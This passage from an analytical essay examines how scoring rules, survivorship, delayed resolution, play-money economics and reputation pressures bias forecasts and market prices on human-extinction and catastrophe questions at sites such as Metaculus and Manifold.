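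For a catastrophe that many people would survive, the incentive to report too high a probability can easily outweigh the incentive to report too low a one. Sempere and Lawsen imagine Good Judgment asking, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, whether there would be a nuclear exchange within two years. If all the danger fell within the roughly 13 days of the crisis, a forecaster who believed the chance was 10% would do best to report 86%. Even with only a 50% chance of surviving an exchange, they would do best to report 76%. The same rule would therefore lead forecasters to overstate the risk of a limited nuclear war and understate the risk of extinction.

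### When the No comes too late

Forecasters can also stop caring about a No that would come years later. CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site started by a research center at Georgetown University, had a question on whether the American government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook between January 2021 and January 2025. Sempere and Lawsen quote a comment by yagudin, who ranked in the top 1% on the site. Yagudin expected a lot of points from a Yes, but said of a No, which could come only in about five years, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

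This is the reverse of the extinction case. The forecaster does not value points after a No, so *v* is zero and the best report is 100%. Truncation does not help here either, because the problem is how much the forecaster cares about the score when it arrives.

The forecaster had good reason not to rely on a score far in the future. Foretell became INFER at the University of Maryland and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which RAND has since ended. The site is now a read-only archive, and users no longer have accounts.

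Many questions on Metaculus have the same lopsided timing, including the main Ragnarök question, which asks about a 10% fall in population by 2100. It can resolve Yes as soon as such a fall has happened, but it can resolve No only in 2100, when hardly any of today's forecasters will be alive. The best report for someone who believes 10% was 9.1% when only deaths in the disaster were taken into account, but the timing pushes it above 10%.

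Suppose any fall would come within about ten years. On the earlier assumptions for shorter questions, a forecaster who survives it has about a 29% chance of being around to enjoy the score. Allowing for the 10% of people who die in the disaster lowers this to 26%, compared with one in 10,000 for a No in 2100. A forecaster who believed the probability was 10% would then report about 12% if they cared equally about points and accuracy, and nearly 100% if they cared only about points. Two questions in the same field, with the same deadline and scoring rule, can therefore have biases in opposite directions, so the gap between forecasts of extinction and catastrophe may be larger than the gap in what forecasters believe.

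### Leaderboards and medals

A score can also take a long time to affect anyone's ranking. For its accuracy medals, Metaculus groups questions by how long they run. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives durations of 1, 2, 5, 10 and more years, each with fixed start and end years. A question goes into the shortest period that satisfies three conditions:

- The period starts before the question opens.
- The question is scheduled to close before the period ends, give or take three days.
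- The question resolves no more than 100 days after the period ends.

The 100 days allow for statistics that are published late, such as GDP figures. Each question belongs to only one period, which keeps long-range and short-range forecasting separate.

The rules imply very long periods for the extinction questions.

| Metaculus question | Years the period must cover | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
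| Extinction five years after AGI | 2024–2035 | 12 years |
| Fewer than 5,000 people because of AI, before 2100 | 2024–2100 | 77 years |
| Ragnarök: 10% fall within five years, by 2100 | 2018–2099 | 82 years |
| Extinction before 2100 | 2017–2099 | 83 years |
| Date of the last human death, if AI causes extinction before 2300 | 2022–2299 | 278 years |

None of these questions fits into a ten-year period, so none can affect the one-, two-, five- or ten-year rankings that forecasters now compete in. Someone trying to win an accuracy medal for 2026 has the same chance whether they deliberately misstate their forecast on the 2100 question, answer it carelessly or skip it.

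Metaculus, by contrast, awards medals for comments and question writing every year. A question's author gets credit for the number of people who forecast on it in each calendar year, whatever the eventual answer. Someone who writes a popular extinction question can therefore earn recognition now, while its forecasters must wait until the end of the century.

A question that resolves early stays in its original period. To explain why, Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise due to resolve No after five years. An optimist forecasts 99% on all ten. The optimist looks brilliant next week, when five have resolved Yes, but very bad five years later, when the other five resolve No. If Metaculus moved early resolutions into a shorter period, the optimist would win a medal for the first five before the others resolved.

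This rule also weakens the upward push on forecasts for the main Ragnarök question. Someone who correctly forecast a catastrophe in 2035 would see their score when the question resolved, but could not receive a medal until 2099 at the earliest.

Keeping questions in their original period stops people from getting credit too early, but it can't correct for survivorship bias. People can only read a leaderboard if humanity has survived, so every extinction question on it will have resolved No. The people who said 0.1% will have the best scores on those questions, whether or not the danger was real.

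### Scoring a single moment

A *spot score* uses only the forecast standing at one chosen time instead of an average. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* worked this way. Metaculus used a snapshot of everyone's forecasts from 17 January to rank contestants and split a $10,000 prize pool. People could update their forecasts later in the year, but this affected only the site's own leaderboards.

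Metaculus has considered a leaderboard of this kind for all its questions, because time-averaging penalizes people who have good judgment but forget to update. One proposal was to rank people by their forecasts when a question is 10% of the way through its life. For the 2100 question, that point came at the end of January 2026.

Spot scoring would remove the need for truncation, because the one forecast that counted would have the same weight whether the answer was Yes or No. It would not solve the incentive problem on extinction questions, because forecasters would still have to survive to receive their scores.

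If only the January 2026 forecast counted, nobody could gain points after that date by shading their forecast or by keeping it up to date. Metaculus prefers averaging because it gives forecasters a reason to update. Updating matters a great deal on such a long question. Someone who believes in a steady risk that adds up to 10% over the life of the 2100 question should be down to about 5% by the end of 2058, if humanity still exists. A figure made up of old forecasts would be nearly twice as high.

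### Who could enter a Yes

Only Metaculus administrators can enter an answer. If Yes means that no humans are left, no administrator would be alive to enter it. Software could in principle enter the answer and calculate the scores, but this would not give forecasters any reason to be honest, because they would not be alive to see their scores.

In its guidance, Metaculus warns against lopsided questions. It accepts questions that lean toward one answer if there is a clear way for them to resolve either Yes or No. It is mainly concerned about questions that can never realistically resolve No, because forecasters could safely bet on Yes. An extinction question has the opposite defect, so forecasters can safely bet on No.

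Under some definitions, a question can resolve Yes while people are still alive. The question on whether AI will cut the population below 5,000 allows up to 4,999 survivors and leaves six months between closing and resolution. But with more than eight billion people alive today, a forecaster's chance of being among the survivors is less than one in a million. To resolve the question, an administrator would also have to survive and have some way to count everyone else.

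Someone who bet on extinction would be more likely to collect after mass uploading, because Manifold's market uses Metaculus's definition of a human, which excludes minds copied into computers. The definition also excludes genetically engineered beings of a different species raised in artificial wombs. It refers to humans known to "the entities operating Metaculus", which allows for administrators who are not human.

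With a loophole like this, *w* is no longer zero, but the forecast would mostly measure the wrong thing. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 9% chance that everyone will be killed and a 1% chance that everyone will be uploaded, with the site still running and the uploads still interested in their scores. Their honest forecast would be 10%. If they cared only about points, they would ignore the 9%, because they could never collect in that case, and report 1.1%. Their best report would rise only to 1.2% if the chance of everyone being killed rose to 19%, but it would double to 2.2% if the chance of mass uploading doubled to 2%.

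## Play-money prices on extinction

The price of an extinction market on Manifold depends on both how likely traders think extinction is and when they can use their mana.

### What a share is worth to someone who must be alive to collect

A Yes share on an event *E* pays M1 if *E* happens. Suppose a trader cares about mana only if they are alive and Manifold is still running when the market resolves, and call that combination survival. If they buy the share at a price *c*, they will have *c* less mana at the end. Without survival, neither the lost mana nor the payout matters to them, so they break even when

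*c* × P(survival) = P(*E* and survival).

Dividing by P(survival) gives *c* = P(*E* | survival), where the bar means "given". The trader should pay the probability they would assign to *E* if they knew they would survive.

A post on LessWrong gets the same price by assuming that extinction cancels the bet and returns the stake. For example, if a share pays when a die lands on 4, 5 or 6, and a 1 cancels all bets, then three of the five remaining faces win. The share is therefore worth 60% of its payout, even though the chance of rolling 4, 5 or 6 is 50%.

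If *E* is extinction, P(*E* | survival) is zero, which is also the best report under a proper scoring rule. For a catastrophe with survivors, the price lies between zero and P(*E*). Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would kill half of humanity. For a trader at average risk, there is a 5% chance that the disaster happens and the trader survives, and a 90% chance that it never happens, so a Yes share is worth 5/95, or 5.3%, of its payout. If Manifold had an even chance of still running after the disaster, the share would be worth 2.7%.

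Some markets cover both extinction and smaller catastrophes. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* resolves Yes whether AI kills one person in ten or everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, commented there that in most cases where AI kills more than 5% of people, it kills everyone. In his view, the market was really about the narrower, less likely case in which AI kills half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement".

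Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and a 1% chance that it kills one person in ten and leaves Manifold running. The probability of a Yes is 11%, but the trader should pay only 0.9/89.9, or 1.0%, which is the probability of a Yes given that the trader survives. If their estimate for extinction rose to 30%, they should pay only 1.3%.

Traders with the same beliefs may also disagree about the price because some are more likely to survive. An Australian commenting on the LessWrong post had considered betting on nuclear war. They expected their government to keep functioning better than most, so they thought a Yes share was worth more to them than to most users. But the markets settle in US dollars, so they could not act on that view.

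Prices on events that merely change the risk of extinction are affected too, though only a little. If extinction has a 10% chance overall but only a 5% chance when *E* happens, a share in *E* is worth 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times its usual price. The LessWrong post concludes that a 9-cent share in a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025, which would have slowed AI development, should have cost about 9.3 cents. This applies only if extinction would come before the market resolves, because after that the bettors have already won or lost.

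The formula also assumes that the trader has no better use for the mana in the meantime. This is a poor assumption for cash, which people can spend before extinction, but a better one for mana, which has few uses besides trading.

### Selling before the end

Manifold tells traders that selling a share always brings in less than waiting for a correct resolution. Yes shares on extinction are an exception because no one would be alive to collect the payout, so traders can only get something for them by selling. Someone who buys 1,000 shares at 5% pays about M50. If an alarming AI incident then pushes the price to 8%, they can sell for about M80.

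But resale alone cannot explain a price above zero. Suppose trading ends at midnight on 31 December 2029 and the market resolves No if anyone is alive the next morning. A person who buys Yes in the last minute has nobody to sell to, and the share pays nothing if they survive, so they should not pay anything for it. A buyer the day before knows this and should not pay anything either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first day of trading.

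This argument, called *backward induction*, assumes that every trader cares only about mana they can use and knows that the others do too. If the price is above zero, at least one of these assumptions is false. Somebody is buying Yes for another reason, or traders expect that somebody will.

Once traders expect such buyers, the price becomes a forecast of later prices. A trader who plans to sell in a year should pay up to the average price they expect then, counting only the cases where they survive. If they see a 40% chance that public alarm will raise the price to 10% and a 60% chance that the price will fall to 3%, they should pay up to 5.8%. Their own estimate of the extinction risk does not affect this calculation, so a trader who puts the risk at 1% would pay the same as one who puts it at 50% if they agreed about what other traders will do.

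Yes shares tend to lose value as the deadline approaches. Suppose everyone else prices the market honestly and believes in a steady risk that adds up to 5% over three years. The price starts at 5%, drops to 3.4% after a year without extinction and 1.7% after two, and reaches zero at the end. On an ordinary market, the small chance of a payout of M1 would make up for this decline, but after extinction nobody would be alive to collect it. Yes buyers can profit only if other traders become worried enough about extinction to more than offset the decline.

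Traders' incentive to buy Yes therefore depends on whether they expect warning signs before extinction. If they expect AI to cause visible accidents for a year or two before it kills everyone, they can buy Yes now and sell later to people frightened by the accidents. A sudden extinction would give them no chance to sell, so it adds nothing to the resale value of Yes, however likely they think it is.

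If Manifold's moderators cancel a market by resolving it N/A, Manifold returns everyone's stakes and takes back any profit that traders made by selling early, which can leave those traders with a negative balance.

### Why No buyers let the price stand

Traders who care about mana and expect to collect it only if they survive should regard No as a sure thing. At a Yes price of 5%, a No share costs M0.95 and pays M1. These traders could push the Yes price toward its minimum by buying No, but they would have to wait for the payout.

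A No share bought for M0.95 pays at most M1 in about three years, a return of 1.7% a year. A trader who can make 10% a year elsewhere on the site could turn M0.75 into about M1 in that time, so they will not pay more than M0.75 for No. They will therefore not buy it until the Yes price exceeds about 25%. The general threshold is 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*, where *r* is the annual return the trader wants and *T* is the number of years left.

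| Annual return the trader wants | 1 year left | 3 years left | 10 years left | 73 years left (a 2100 deadline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 18.0% | 76% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 13.6% | 38.6% | 97% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 24.9% | 61.4% | 99.9% |

Each figure is the lowest Yes price at which that trader would start buying No. Below it, profit-seekers have no reason to buy Yes or No, so the price can stay wherever the last person with another motive left it. A 5% price on a 2030 market is therefore compatible with a wide range of beliefs about the risk, including that it is negligible.

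For markets with a deadline in 2100, the wait is so long that hardly any price would attract a No buyer. In June 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator* page listed a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, with 814 traders and a probability of 14%. A No share bought at M0.86 would have returned about 0.2% a year if the market resolved No in 2100.

Long waits discourage traders on any distant question, but extinction markets also lack the usual means of correcting prices that contradict each other. A market on extinction from any cause should never trade below one on extinction from AI alone with the same deadline, because the first includes the second. Jack, who created Manifold's any-cause market for 2030, noticed that it was trading below the AI-only market and was not surprised. He thought the incentives that normally make prediction markets accurate work against accuracy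 on questions like this.

On an ordinary topic, a trader could buy Yes in the lower-priced market and No in the higher-priced one, and profit whatever happened. In extinction markets, the Yes shares pay out only when everyone is dead, so a trader who wants mana does better to buy only No, if they trade at all. The price gap between the two markets can therefore last for years.

### Polls weighted by mana

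Some people buy Yes even though they expect to lose the mana. In 2024, a regular Manifold user complained about a handful of long-term markets, often on AI extinction, where a few very rich users held the price where they wanted it. The user acknowledged that these traders might be giving up mana to draw attention to a danger, but still called the result a market failure.

Holding up a low price is cheap because Yes shares cost much less than No shares. Suppose somebody wants to keep an extinction market at 10% with three years left, and places a limit order for M1,000 of Yes at that price. To fill the order, other traders must spend M9,000 on 10,000 No shares at M0.90 each. They will earn M1,000, or 3.6% a year. The person placing the order needs only M1,000, which every new user gets free. Buying that much would cost about $10 at the rate one trader quoted in January 2026.

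A commenter on Kendiukhov's doom markets called them "mana-weighted polls" but acknowledged that a poll might be what Kendiukhov wanted. The commenter found the results interesting but advised care in interpreting them. Unlike an ordinary poll, which counts everyone once, these markets weight each person's opinion by how much mana they are willing to lose or tie up, so a user with a lot of mana and a strong opinion can outweigh hundreds of others.

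There is a good argument for weighting by wealth in a normal play-money market because, as Servan-Schreiber points out, traders who start with the same amount can gain influence only by being right consistently. On Manifold, people can also gain influence by buying mana, or by earning it for writing popular questions or making a prediction every day, right or wrong. Extinction markets have a further problem. Like a leaderboard, they can reward only people who bet on survival, so mana passes from worried traders to unworried ones, whatever the real danger was. Over a series of such markets, people who keep buying Yes lose their influence.

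In another online exchange, a defender of the markets argued that the skew toward No was probably small. Manifold does not use real money, so the defender suspected that most people were answering in good faith, and noted that the markets gave much the same answer as expert surveys. The other participant replied that this agreement shows only that the sources are correlated. They accepted that the bias might not matter much if the market was acting as a poll, but said that a poll lacks the features that are supposed to make a market better than a survey.

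The defender is probably right that few people would misrepresent their view of human extinction for a few cents' worth of mana. But if traders are simply stating their views, the price is no better than a survey of self-selected respondents that gives more weight to those with the most mana to spare.

### What mana has been worth

How much traders care about mana depends partly on what they can do with it, and Manifold has changed this several times.

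Manifold at first let users donate their winnings to a charity of their choice at a rate of M100 to the dollar. In April 2024 the company announced that the rate would soon change to M1,000 to the dollar. Henri (2024), in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, urged people to give before the change on 1 May. Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen replied that the company had issued about $1.2 million of mana and had $1.5 million in the bank. According to Manifold's *Why pivot*, users had bought about $130,000 of mana in total, while the company was on track to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, mostly from a grant.

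The option to donate play money to charity made profits from selling Yes more valuable, because a trader could turn them into a real donation before any disaster. It added nothing for a trader who held Yes until extinction, since no charity would be left to receive the money. It also gave No buyers more reason to sell early. They could turn a position worth M950 into a $9.50 donation immediately, while holding it for another three years would add only 50 cents. The announced cut in the donation rate gave both sides a further reason to sell that was unrelated to extinction. A trader with M10,000 in a long-dated market could give $100 before the deadline and only $10 after it.

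**Cash prizes.** Manifold's sweepstakes, which it ended by March 2025, used a second currency called sweepcash. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, users could redeem sweepcash for dollars, with a minimum withdrawal of $25, but could not convert mana into it. Manifold's staff chose which markets to offer in sweepcash. An extinction market in sweepcash would have been a cash bet, so fewer people would have bought Yes just to state an opinion.

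A long wait deters No buyers, but lending them mana against their shares should encourage them to buy. Manifold gives every user free daily loans of 1% to 3% of the value of their positions, up to the amount they paid for each one. Someone who spends M950 on No at a 5% Yes price and borrows 1% a day will have borrowed back the whole stake in about 100 days. They repay the loan when the market resolves and keep the M50 profit.

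For a trader who wants a 10% annual return, having the stake partly locked up for those 100 days costs about M13, and M50 in three years is worth about M38 now, so the trade becomes attractive. Loans like these lower the Yes price at which this trader starts buying No from about 25% to about 2%.

Limits on borrowing bring back much of the problem. An ordinary user's total loans cannot exceed their *equity*, the value of their positions minus what they owe, and their loans on any one market cannot exceed 5% of that equity. Once traders reach the overall limit, any mana they put in a 2030 market is again unavailable for use elsewhere. In the comments on *New financial system*, Manifold's January 2026 announcement of loan changes, a trader with about M126,000 in loans said they saw returns of over 5% on a three-year market but had no way to invest. Another warned that an overall limit pushes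 people toward short-term markets.

Paying subscribers can borrow more through margin loans at 0.03% interest a day, or about 11.6% a year compounded. A trader who borrowed the full price of a No share for three years would break even only if the Yes price was above 28%, so these loans suit quick trades rather than extinction markets.

In January 2026, Manifold also briefly paid 5% annual interest on open positions. On a three-year extinction market priced at 5%, this would have raised the return on No from 1.7% to nearly 7% a year. It would have encouraged traders to bet idle mana on No more than it encouraged them to choose No over other trades, since those earned the same interest. Manifold withdrew the payments, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect them.

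Manifold now says that users can spend mana on creating, subsidizing and betting on markets, but cannot convert it to cash. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) still says that people can donate mana to charity, but Manifold's own list of uses does not include this. In a small 2026 market on Manifold about the company's next big change, traders gave a 37% chance that it would involve turning mana into donations and a 10% chance that it would involve cashing mana out. They evidently thought that charity conversion had ended but might return.

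Because mana has no outside use, traders have less reason to avoid buying Yes, or to correct a price by buying No, than they did under sweepstakes or the old charity rate. The current rules therefore favor trading to express an opinion on either side, and they make it easier for a trader to keep a price high.

Manifold also offers markets that never resolve. One in November 2026 was *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, a perpetual market that follows a futures price from another exchange. Traders on one side pay those on the other a small hourly fee, and they can take profits without waiting for an answer. A similar market on extinction would need an outside price to follow, and the only candidates are other people's forecasts.

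### Does play money cost accuracy?

On ordinary questions, play money has often done as well as cash. Servan-Schreiber's early experiment began as a bet with the economist Justin Wolfers, who thought that forecasting markets needed real money. For a full American football season of more than 200 games, they compared NewsFutures, Servan-Schreiber's play-money market, with TradeSports, a cash market. They entered both in a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters. The play-money market finished sixth and the cash market eighth. With David Pennock and Brian Galebach, they published the comparison in 2004 as *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*

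NewsFutures gave small cash prizes to its best performers, so the experiment did not test play money alone. Hypermind, a later market that Servan-Schreiber founded, also pays cash prizes, totaling $5,000 a year. He compared it with two cash markets on four political surprises of 2016 and 2017, including Brexit and Donald Trump's election. Hypermind was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair. Four events is a small sample, and he was judging his own product, but the result fits the football experiment.

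More money does not reliably make cash markets more accurate either. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 American elections. PredictIt, which had long limited traders to $850 per market, did better than chance on 93% of its markets, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket, which had by far the most money.

That measure counts how often a market favored the correct outcome, not how strongly. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that Polymarket had better Brier scores than Kalshi in all seven battleground states in the last month of the 2024 presidential race. The paper also gives some evidence that incentives matter. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts ran for only six days, attracted little trading, and were less accurate as a result.

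Manifold's record is mixed. In 2024 the critic mentioned above put its average Brier score at 0.168, worse than Metaculus's 0.111, and noted that its forecasts tend to overestimate the chance that things will happen. But the two sites host different questions, and a Manifold employee replied that its many personal questions are harder to predict. The employee also said that Manifold generally beat Kalshi and Polymarket. In the Astral Codex Ten forecasting contest for 2022, Manifold placed in the top 0.5%. In the next year's contest it did worse than a simple average of the same number of contestants.

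None of these results carry over to extinction. After a football game or an election, the traders who were right have more mana to bet on the next question, so over a season of games influence shifts toward the better forecasters. An extinction market can shift influence only toward people who bet on survival, because no traders would be left after an extinction. Survivorship bias also prevents anyone from checking whether the market's prices were accurate.

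The football result may even count against trusting Manifold's extinction prices. If play money works as well as cash because traders care about winning it, Manifold's traders have much the same reason as cash bettors to avoid buying Yes. If they don't care about winning mana, they may answer honestly, but then the accuracy of markets whose traders did care is no evidence that their answers are accurate.

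## Reputation and status before the outcome is known

Besides points and mana, forecasters can gain two kinds of reputation. A *track record* is a history of scores, which grows as questions resolve and improves when the forecaster is right. *Standing* is what other people think of a forecaster today. Forecasters can gain it by seeming right to people who don't know the answer yet, and can enjoy it for years before any extinction.

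### A track record that only survivors can read

Imagine a site that asks every January whether humanity will go extinct that year. One forecaster always says 10%, and everyone else says 1%. When the answer is No, the forecaster's log score is ln 0.90 and everyone else's is ln 0.99, so the forecaster loses 9.5 Peer points. Ten such years cost 95 points. The median Peer score on a Yes/No question is +2, so it would take about 48 median results on ordinary questions to make up the loss. (If everyone lowered their forecasts steadily as each year passed, the loss would be about half as large, because Metaculus averages scores over time.)

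A Yes resolution would have earned the forecaster 230 points. If the risk really was 10% a year, their expected gain was 14.5 points a year. But nobody could ever see the 230 points, because nobody would be alive after a Yes. At that risk, humanity has a 35% chance of surviving ten years, and if it does, the one forecaster who was right about the risk will be at the bottom of the leaderboard.

The ten Nos are still some evidence against the forecaster. Ten Nos in a row had a 90% chance if the risk was 1% a year and a 35% chance if it was 10%, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a 72% probability. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can use this evidence, since they could not have observed any other result.

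Some methods of combining forecasts give more weight to people with better past scores. For example, if one group always forecasts 1% and another group of equal size always forecasts 10%, such a method could use Bayes' rule to weight each group by how well it predicted the results so far.

| Years survived | Weight on the 10% group | Combined forecast for the next year | Chance of surviving this long if 10% is right |
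|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% | 35% |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% | 12% |
| 30 | 5% | 1.5% | 4% |

As long as humanity survives, the combined figure falls toward 1%, even if 10% is right. This is reasonable if the risk is the same every year and survival counts as evidence, but not if the danger is new, because ten safe years before a dangerous technology exists are weak evidence about the first year after it arrives. A cruder method that ignored forecasters with a negative total score would drop the 10% group after one year. The community prediction on Metaculus avoids this problem because it weights forecasts by how recent they are, not by who made them.

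Worried forecasters can also protect their records by skipping extinction questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who wants a good average Brier score should skip questions with middling probabilities, even if they know the exact probability. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should answer only questions with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. That forecaster would expect to improve their average by answering an extinction question if they believed the probability was 1%, but to worsen it if they believed it was 30%. The published figure would then be too low even if everyone who answered was honest.

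This is mainly a reason not to rely on future track records from short-range extinction questions. The main Metaculus questions have years or decades to run, so almost no one's record includes one yet.

### The pull of an audience

A small model shows what a wish for approval can do to a forecast. Say the audience regards some probability *a* as sensible and thinks less of forecasters the further they stray from it. Let this penalty work like the log score, with *a* in place of the true probability. A forecaster who believes *p*, and who gives accuracy a weight of *h* and approval a weight of *k*, chooses the report *q* that maximizes

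*h*[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)] + *k*[*a* ln *q* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*)].

The best report is (*hp* + *ka*)/(*h* + *k*), a weighted average of the forecaster's belief and the audience's figure. The table shows the result for someone who cares equally about accuracy and approval.

| Belief | Best report if the audience favors 1% | Best report if the audience favors 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5.5% |
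| 10% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 22% | 11.5% | 16% |

The same desire for approval can therefore raise or lower a forecast, depending on whom the forecaster wants to impress.

**Looking clever** pushes forecasts down, as with the Metaculus users who talked about betting the minimum on the 2100 question.

**Fear of looking alarmist** usually pushes forecasts down too. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% and suspected that many others had anchored on two estimates of about 10% in the tournament's background material, by the philosophers Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith. The participant suspected that these people saw 10% as the "doomer" position and did not want to seem even crazier by going above it.

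A ceiling like this would hold down the highest estimates, but it could also raise low ones by making 10% look respectable. However, the participant was guessing at other people's motives, and people anchor on numbers they have just read even when nobody else will see their estimates. Another commenter pointed out that four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk in the tournament's material were 5%.

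*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar fear in conversation. MIRI campaigns against building superhuman AI. Nate Soares, who wrote the essay, thinks many people voice their concerns about AI as if they were ashamed of them. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, he criticizes people who retreat to saying that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is really small. He thinks hardly anyone who has studied the subject believes the chance is that small. If he is right, some people understate their estimates to sound reasonable, and they might do the same on a forecasting site.

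**Showing concern or loyalty** pushes forecasts up among people who already worry about extinction. One EA Forum user wrote of feeling social pressure within their own circle to accept Soares's argument that Carlsmith's method of estimating AI risk, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps that must all happen, gives too low a figure. Jobs could have a similar effect. A commenter on the XPT suggested that people who work on existential risk need it to look serious to keep their jobs, but admitted to not being quite that cynical.

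Not everyone feels this pressure. Another forum user, who is skeptical about AI risk, said people had mostly ignored their arguments but had not maligned or censored the user. Someone replied that this user's probabilities were fairly close to the forum's median. People who thought extinction about as likely as being killed by lightning might have been treated differently.

Staying near the displayed median pulls forecasts toward the crowd, from above or below, and is also a good way to score well. In a 2021 piece by Lawsen and Sempere, one of the two, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, judged that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the median. Metaculus was using its older points system at the time. It hides the community prediction at the start of many tournament questions to prevent this copying.

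Forecasters on an extinction question may copy others out of modesty. A biology expert in the XPT said that on the AI questions they went with what everyone else was predicting, because they had little to add. Such copying isn't meant to mislead, but it increases the number of forecasts without adding information, so a median of 1% from 1,800 people represents fewer than 1,800 separate judgments if some of them copied.

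### Why reputation pulls forecasts together

Economists have studied this problem among managers and financial forecasters, who have careers to protect. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers may copy each other's investments and ignore their own good information. This wastes information but can be the best choice for a manager who wants to look competent.

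Their model has two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart, with useful private information, or dumb, with useless information, and neither knows which. Employers see both decisions, later learn whether the investment would have paid off, and then judge how likely each manager is to be smart.

In one example, an investment has a 60% chance of success, and each manager's private information is right 70% of the time. The first manager receives good news and invests. The second can work out what the first must have seen, which raises the chance of success to 78%, but the second manager's own news is bad, which brings it back down to 60%. Success is still more likely than failure, so the second manager will probably look smarter by investing. The second manager therefore invests too, and the bad news stays hidden from the market.

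Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would herd only if smart managers tended to make similar mistakes, so that a manager who disagreed with a colleague would look dumb. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, proved that herding requires similar mistakes only in a special case. In the example above, the second manager copies the first even if their errors are unrelated.

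The incentive to copy is even stronger when one outcome is very unlikely. A forecaster with private evidence that raises the chance of extinction from 1% to 10% still expects humanity to survive. If they want to look well informed when the result comes in, they do better to agree with the people at 1%. This would be true even if they could be rewarded after an extinction.

A laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, supports part of the theory. Some participants reported on an uncertain outcome, and others compared the reports with the result to judge how well informed the reporters were. Reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. A consensus of 1% leaves very little uncertainty, so reputation should distort extinction forecasts more than forecasts of a close election, as long as the audience expects to see the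 result.

### How far reputation shifts a number

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) calculates the size of the effect for forecasts of a number such as economic growth. All forecasters start with the same public estimate, and each also receives a private signal. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the more reliable one.

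Suppose the public estimate of growth is 2%, a forecaster's private signal is 4%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3%. An audience that takes forecasts at face value would infer from it that the forecaster's signal was 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, so a signal of 4% will probably look inaccurate when the true figure comes out. To look more accurate, the forecaster reports 2.5%, which is what an honest person with a signal of 3% would have forecast.

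In general, if an honest forecaster gives the private signal a weight of *w*, a forecaster who wants to look well informed gives it *w*². Here the weight falls from one-half to one-quarter.

This works only while the audience is naive. If the audience understands the incentive, forecasters can no longer fool it, but they also cannot convey everything they know. In one equilibrium, they say only whether their signal was high or low. The forecasts are then correct on average but less precise than honest ones.

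An audience could avoid the problem by committing in advance to judge people only by the size of their errors. A scoring rule evaluates forecasters this way, but their colleagues, employers and readers have made no such commitment.

The result depends on forecasters knowing no more about their own ability than the audience does. If they know they are good, they have a reason to exaggerate how far they differ from the public estimate, because well-informed people's views tend to lie further from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a study by Lamont that fits this idea, which found that older forecasters strayed further from the consensus. On a forecasting site, newcomers might therefore stay near the median while confident veterans overstate their disagreement with it.

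The 2006 model also assumes that the audience eventually sees the outcome, but nobody will be alive to see an extinction question resolve Yes. The paper discusses two earlier models that are closer to this case. In Brandenburger and Polak's model, the stock market judges managers' decisions before the outcome is known, and managers lean toward what the market already believes. In Prendergast and Stole's model, the market never sees the outcome, and managers exaggerate to show that they are able. The audience for a forecast on the 2100 question has to judge it now and will probably never see the result. In theory, reputation could therefore push the forecast toward the crowd or away from it, depending on how sure the forecaster is of their own ability.

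### Why prizes push forecasts apart

Contests that reward only the winners encourage people to disagree with the crowd. In the growth example, honest forecasts cluster around the public estimate of 2%, so a contestant who wins with a forecast near 2% shares the prize with many more people than one who wins with a forecast further from it. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of a very large contest, where the closest forecast wins, the contestant who expects 3% therefore reports about 3.2%.

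Studies of financial analysts, who often compete for places in published rankings, mostly find that they exaggerate rather than herd, though some economists doubt that the statistical tests are strong enough to tell the two apart. Real forecasters have several motives at once, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, competition and bias in a single model.

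Sempere and Lawsen simulated a small contest on a forecasting site in which one contestant knew the exact probabilities for five questions with numerical answers and 30 rivals were less accurate. When the perfect forecaster reported its true forecasts, it finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much more than the 9.7% expected from luck alone. The best distortion of one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The true gains are probably slightly smaller, because Sempere and Lawsen picked the best of many distortions and each estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

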